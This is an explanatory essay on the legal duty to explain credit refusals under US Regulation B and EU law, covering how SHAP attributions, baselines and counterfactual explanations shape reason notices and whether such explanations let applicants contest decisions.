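American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B contains the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the main requirements:

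- The statement must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.
- The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see its relevance. The official example is the age of a car.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

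Regulation B requires lenders to identify the principal reasons for a decision but not to rank them. If a lender lists four reasons, swapping the second and third makes no legal difference, but swapping the fourth and fifth changes which reasons appear in the notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require a ranking. When a lender relies on a credit score, it must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit enquiries, listed in order of their importance to the score.

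### From attributions to reason codes

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't prescribe one way of choosing the reasons, but it approves two. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. These are two baselines, and they can produce different notices. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 57:

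| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall from all | Shortfall from just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 24 | 15 | 4 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 12 | 20 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | 15 | 22 | 25 | 7 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 57 | 92 | 81 | 35 | 24 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces income and recent enquiries, and the second produces debt ratio and length of credit history. The second method leaves out income because it compares the applicant with people who only just pass, and they tend to have modest incomes too but make up for them with low debts and long credit histories. Both notices are accurate, and the applicant will probably never learn which comparison the lender made.

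A neural network or an ensemble of trees does not assign points to each input, so the lender can calculate attributions instead, often SHAP values. The lender keeps the inputs that lowered the score, ranks them by how much they lowered it, and translates the top ones into standard phrases called reason codes.

Translating inputs into phrases can change their ranking. Suppose income has an attribution of −8, and three inputs about late payments have −6, −5 and −4. Income ranks first on its own, but if the lender uses one phrase for all three payment inputs, they add up to −15 and rank first instead. Adding them is legitimate because the attributions are additive, but the ranking then depends on how many inputs the lender groups under each phrase.

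The choice of baseline can even leave a refused applicant with no reasons. The applicant from the first section has a = 0.5 and b = 3, which gives a score of 4 under the formula 2a + b. The lender requires 5 in this example. Compared with the average applicant, who scores 0, both facts count in the applicant's favour, so there are no negative contributions to list. If the baseline is instead applicants who just passed, and they average a = 1.5 and b = 2 for a score of 5, the contributions are −2 for a and +1 for b, so a is the only adverse reason. An additive method always gives at least one negative contribution when the baseline scores higher than the applicant, so applicants who just passed are a safer comparison than the average applicant. That comparison is also closer to what a refused person wants to know.

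Someone who applies in March and again in June with the same file could also get different reasons if the lender retrained its model in between. Both notices can be accurate if each describes the model that made the decision, so the lender needs to save the model and the baseline records with each decision. Averaging attributions over retrained models, as Caraker and colleagues propose, would give steadier reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with a duty to describe the factors actually scored.

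If the lender estimates SHAP values from samples, the notice can change even if the model isn't retrained. Goldwasser and Hooker give one test for which inputs belong in the top four, in any order, and another for a full order. The first better matches what Regulation B requires.

### Changes to the American rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 circular bars lenders from using a model so complex that they can't give the specific and accurate reasons the duty requires, and it doesn't accept a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence. Bathaee feared this sort of ban, although the circular covers only lending. A note adds that post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. This warning applies more to LIME than to exact Shapley values, which involve no approximation once the lender has chosen the baseline.

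The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) not to rely on the checklist of reasons on the official sample forms if none of those reasons was specific and accurate for the case.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 pieces of guidance, including both circulars, on 12 May 2025. The bureau's reasons were general and did not concern explanations of models. It now wants to issue guidance only when that guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it does not think companies' reliance on the old guidance is a reason to keep it. The bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

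The duty remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits. But the guidance never bound lenders, and a court may give it less weight now that the agency has withdrawn it.

Changes to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its unequal results. Cooley does not list any change to the notice of reasons.

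Removing the effects test makes discrimination through proxies harder to challenge. Suppose a notice names an applicant's district, and the district largely reveals ethnicity. Previously, unequal results could support a claim without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. They are no longer enough, so Bathaee's gatekeeping problem now arises in lending too. NCLC argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

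### European rights to an explanation

Several overlapping EU laws give people a right to some kind of explanation. The oldest relevant one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

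The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

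The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers loans more specifically. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. This includes the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, to state their own view, and to request a review. This right is broader than the one in the GDPR in that it applies even when the lender's decision is not fully automated.

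Article 86 of the AI Act applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it is debatable how the article could operate without those definitions.

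For consumer loans, Article 86 may add little, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 18(8) applies instead in credit scoring. Because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 may still apply in some cases, for example if a lender explains its scoring but not how the score affected the final decision.

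None of these provisions requires a ranking, or even an attribution. "Main elements" comes closest, but like "principal reasons" in Regulation B, it requires selecting factors, not ordering them. A lender could use a ranking to choose what to mention, but sending the customer only a table of SHAP values would be risky, given what the court said about formulas.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties to find which best suit the AI Act. On avoiding false negatives (leaving out inputs that affect the output), SHAP scored 5 and LIME scored 2. The scores are judgements based on published research. ChatGPT produced first drafts, and the researchers changed all of them. They say that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The 5 for SHAP also looks too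 generous, since in an example from Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP gives a value of exactly zero to the one input that determines the output.

Górski objects to relying on such methods at all. He argues that a technical account can satisfy the letter of the law while leaving the customer no better informed, and that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification for the decision. This goes beyond the wording of Article 18(8), which refers to the logic of the processing, but it fits another part of the same article, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate financial information.

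### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different personal data resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. In Huang and Grote's example, a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. Their method looks for an altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

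λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the altered case is from getting that output, and the second measures how much has changed. The number λ sets the balance between them. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, then reports the altered case. For the distance, they recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

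This measure divides the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. If incomes vary more in euros than credit histories vary in days, a €1,000 change in income counts for less than a 1,000-day change in the length of a credit history. Adding up absolute changes also favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

The applicant in the earlier example has a score of 4 and needs at least 5. Raising a by 0.5 would be enough, and so would raising b by 1. If both inputs have a deviation of 1, the distances are 0.5 and 1, and the answer is to raise a. If the deviation of a is 0.4 instead, its distance becomes 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the answer for the same model and applicant is to raise b.

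The changes can also be mixed in endless ways, such as raising a by 0.25 and b by 0.5. With this formula, one change is the smallest, but a neural network's boundary can curve so that several quite different changes are almost equally small, and the search may find a different one each time. DiCE, a popular program, is designed to return a varied set of changes. Sovrano and colleagues gave it the lowest score for stability, partly because its search starts from a random point.

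Having many correct answers helps an applicant who wants options, because some changes, such as cancelling a credit card, are possible for them while others, such as becoming younger, are not. It also helps a lender with something to hide. If either a higher income or a different district would have reversed the decision, the lender can truthfully mention only the income.

### Contesting a decision

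Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions as well as plan for the next application. Two 2026 papers dispute this. Both distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which the applicant accepts the refusal and tries to meet the lender's conditions later. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs evidence that it was wrong, but a faithful account of the model shows only how the model reached that decision.

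Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations can at best reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved somebody who earned €200 more a year. The applicant may feel that two such similar people should get the same answer, but even if that is right, the mistake could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a *larger* loan would raise the chance of approval. The model is probably wrong about some similar applications, but its decision on this one may still be correct.

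They name three kinds of evidence that should make a lender change its mind by its own standards:

- equally well-supported models that disagree about this applicant,
- a mistake in the applicant's data that changed the decision, and
- further facts about the applicant that would overturn the decision if the lender considered them.

They also argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence. The case is strong for evidence of data errors but weaker for evidence that models disagree, because equally good models will often disagree about applicants near the pass mark. A lender that approved applicants whenever models disagreed would in effect lower the pass mark and take on more risk than it had chosen.

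Huang and Grote similarly consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. Suppose somebody typed 3 for b in the lender's formula when the applicant's true value was 4. With the correct value, the score would have been 5, enough for approval. If both inputs have a deviation of 1, the counterfactual raises a and leaves b unchanged. A table of contributions against the average applicant is no better, since it shows b as the applicant's strongest point. Anybody who saw the recorded 3 would spot the mistake at once.

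There is also a good case for telling people which inputs mattered most. Huang and Grote quote Wachter and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals identify key variables behind a decision, which gives people something to challenge. The American notice has a similar purpose. The Senate report behind it, which the 2022 circular quotes, said applicants would use the reasons to correct decisions based on wrong information. If a lender tells someone they were refused for missed payments, and they never missed one, they know what to dispute. The typing error went unnoticed only because the explanation named a different input.

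An explanation can also be enough on its own when an applicant complains that the lender used information it had no right to use. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant financial information, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race or sex. If a faithful explanation shows that a model marked an applicant down for their sex, the applicant has grounds for a complaint whether or not they would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such cases aside because they consider only whether a decision follows from the lender's own principles.

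Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The applicant with the typing error could ask what would have happened with b at 4, and somebody who suspected discrimination could change only the sex on the form. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend running the model to answer a precise question, but here the applicant chooses the question. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or search for a false application that would pass. But applicants also have to guess which questions will be useful, and someone who doesn't know that the lender recorded a 3 has no particular reason to ask about a 4. Lenders could help by sending people the data they used along with the decision.
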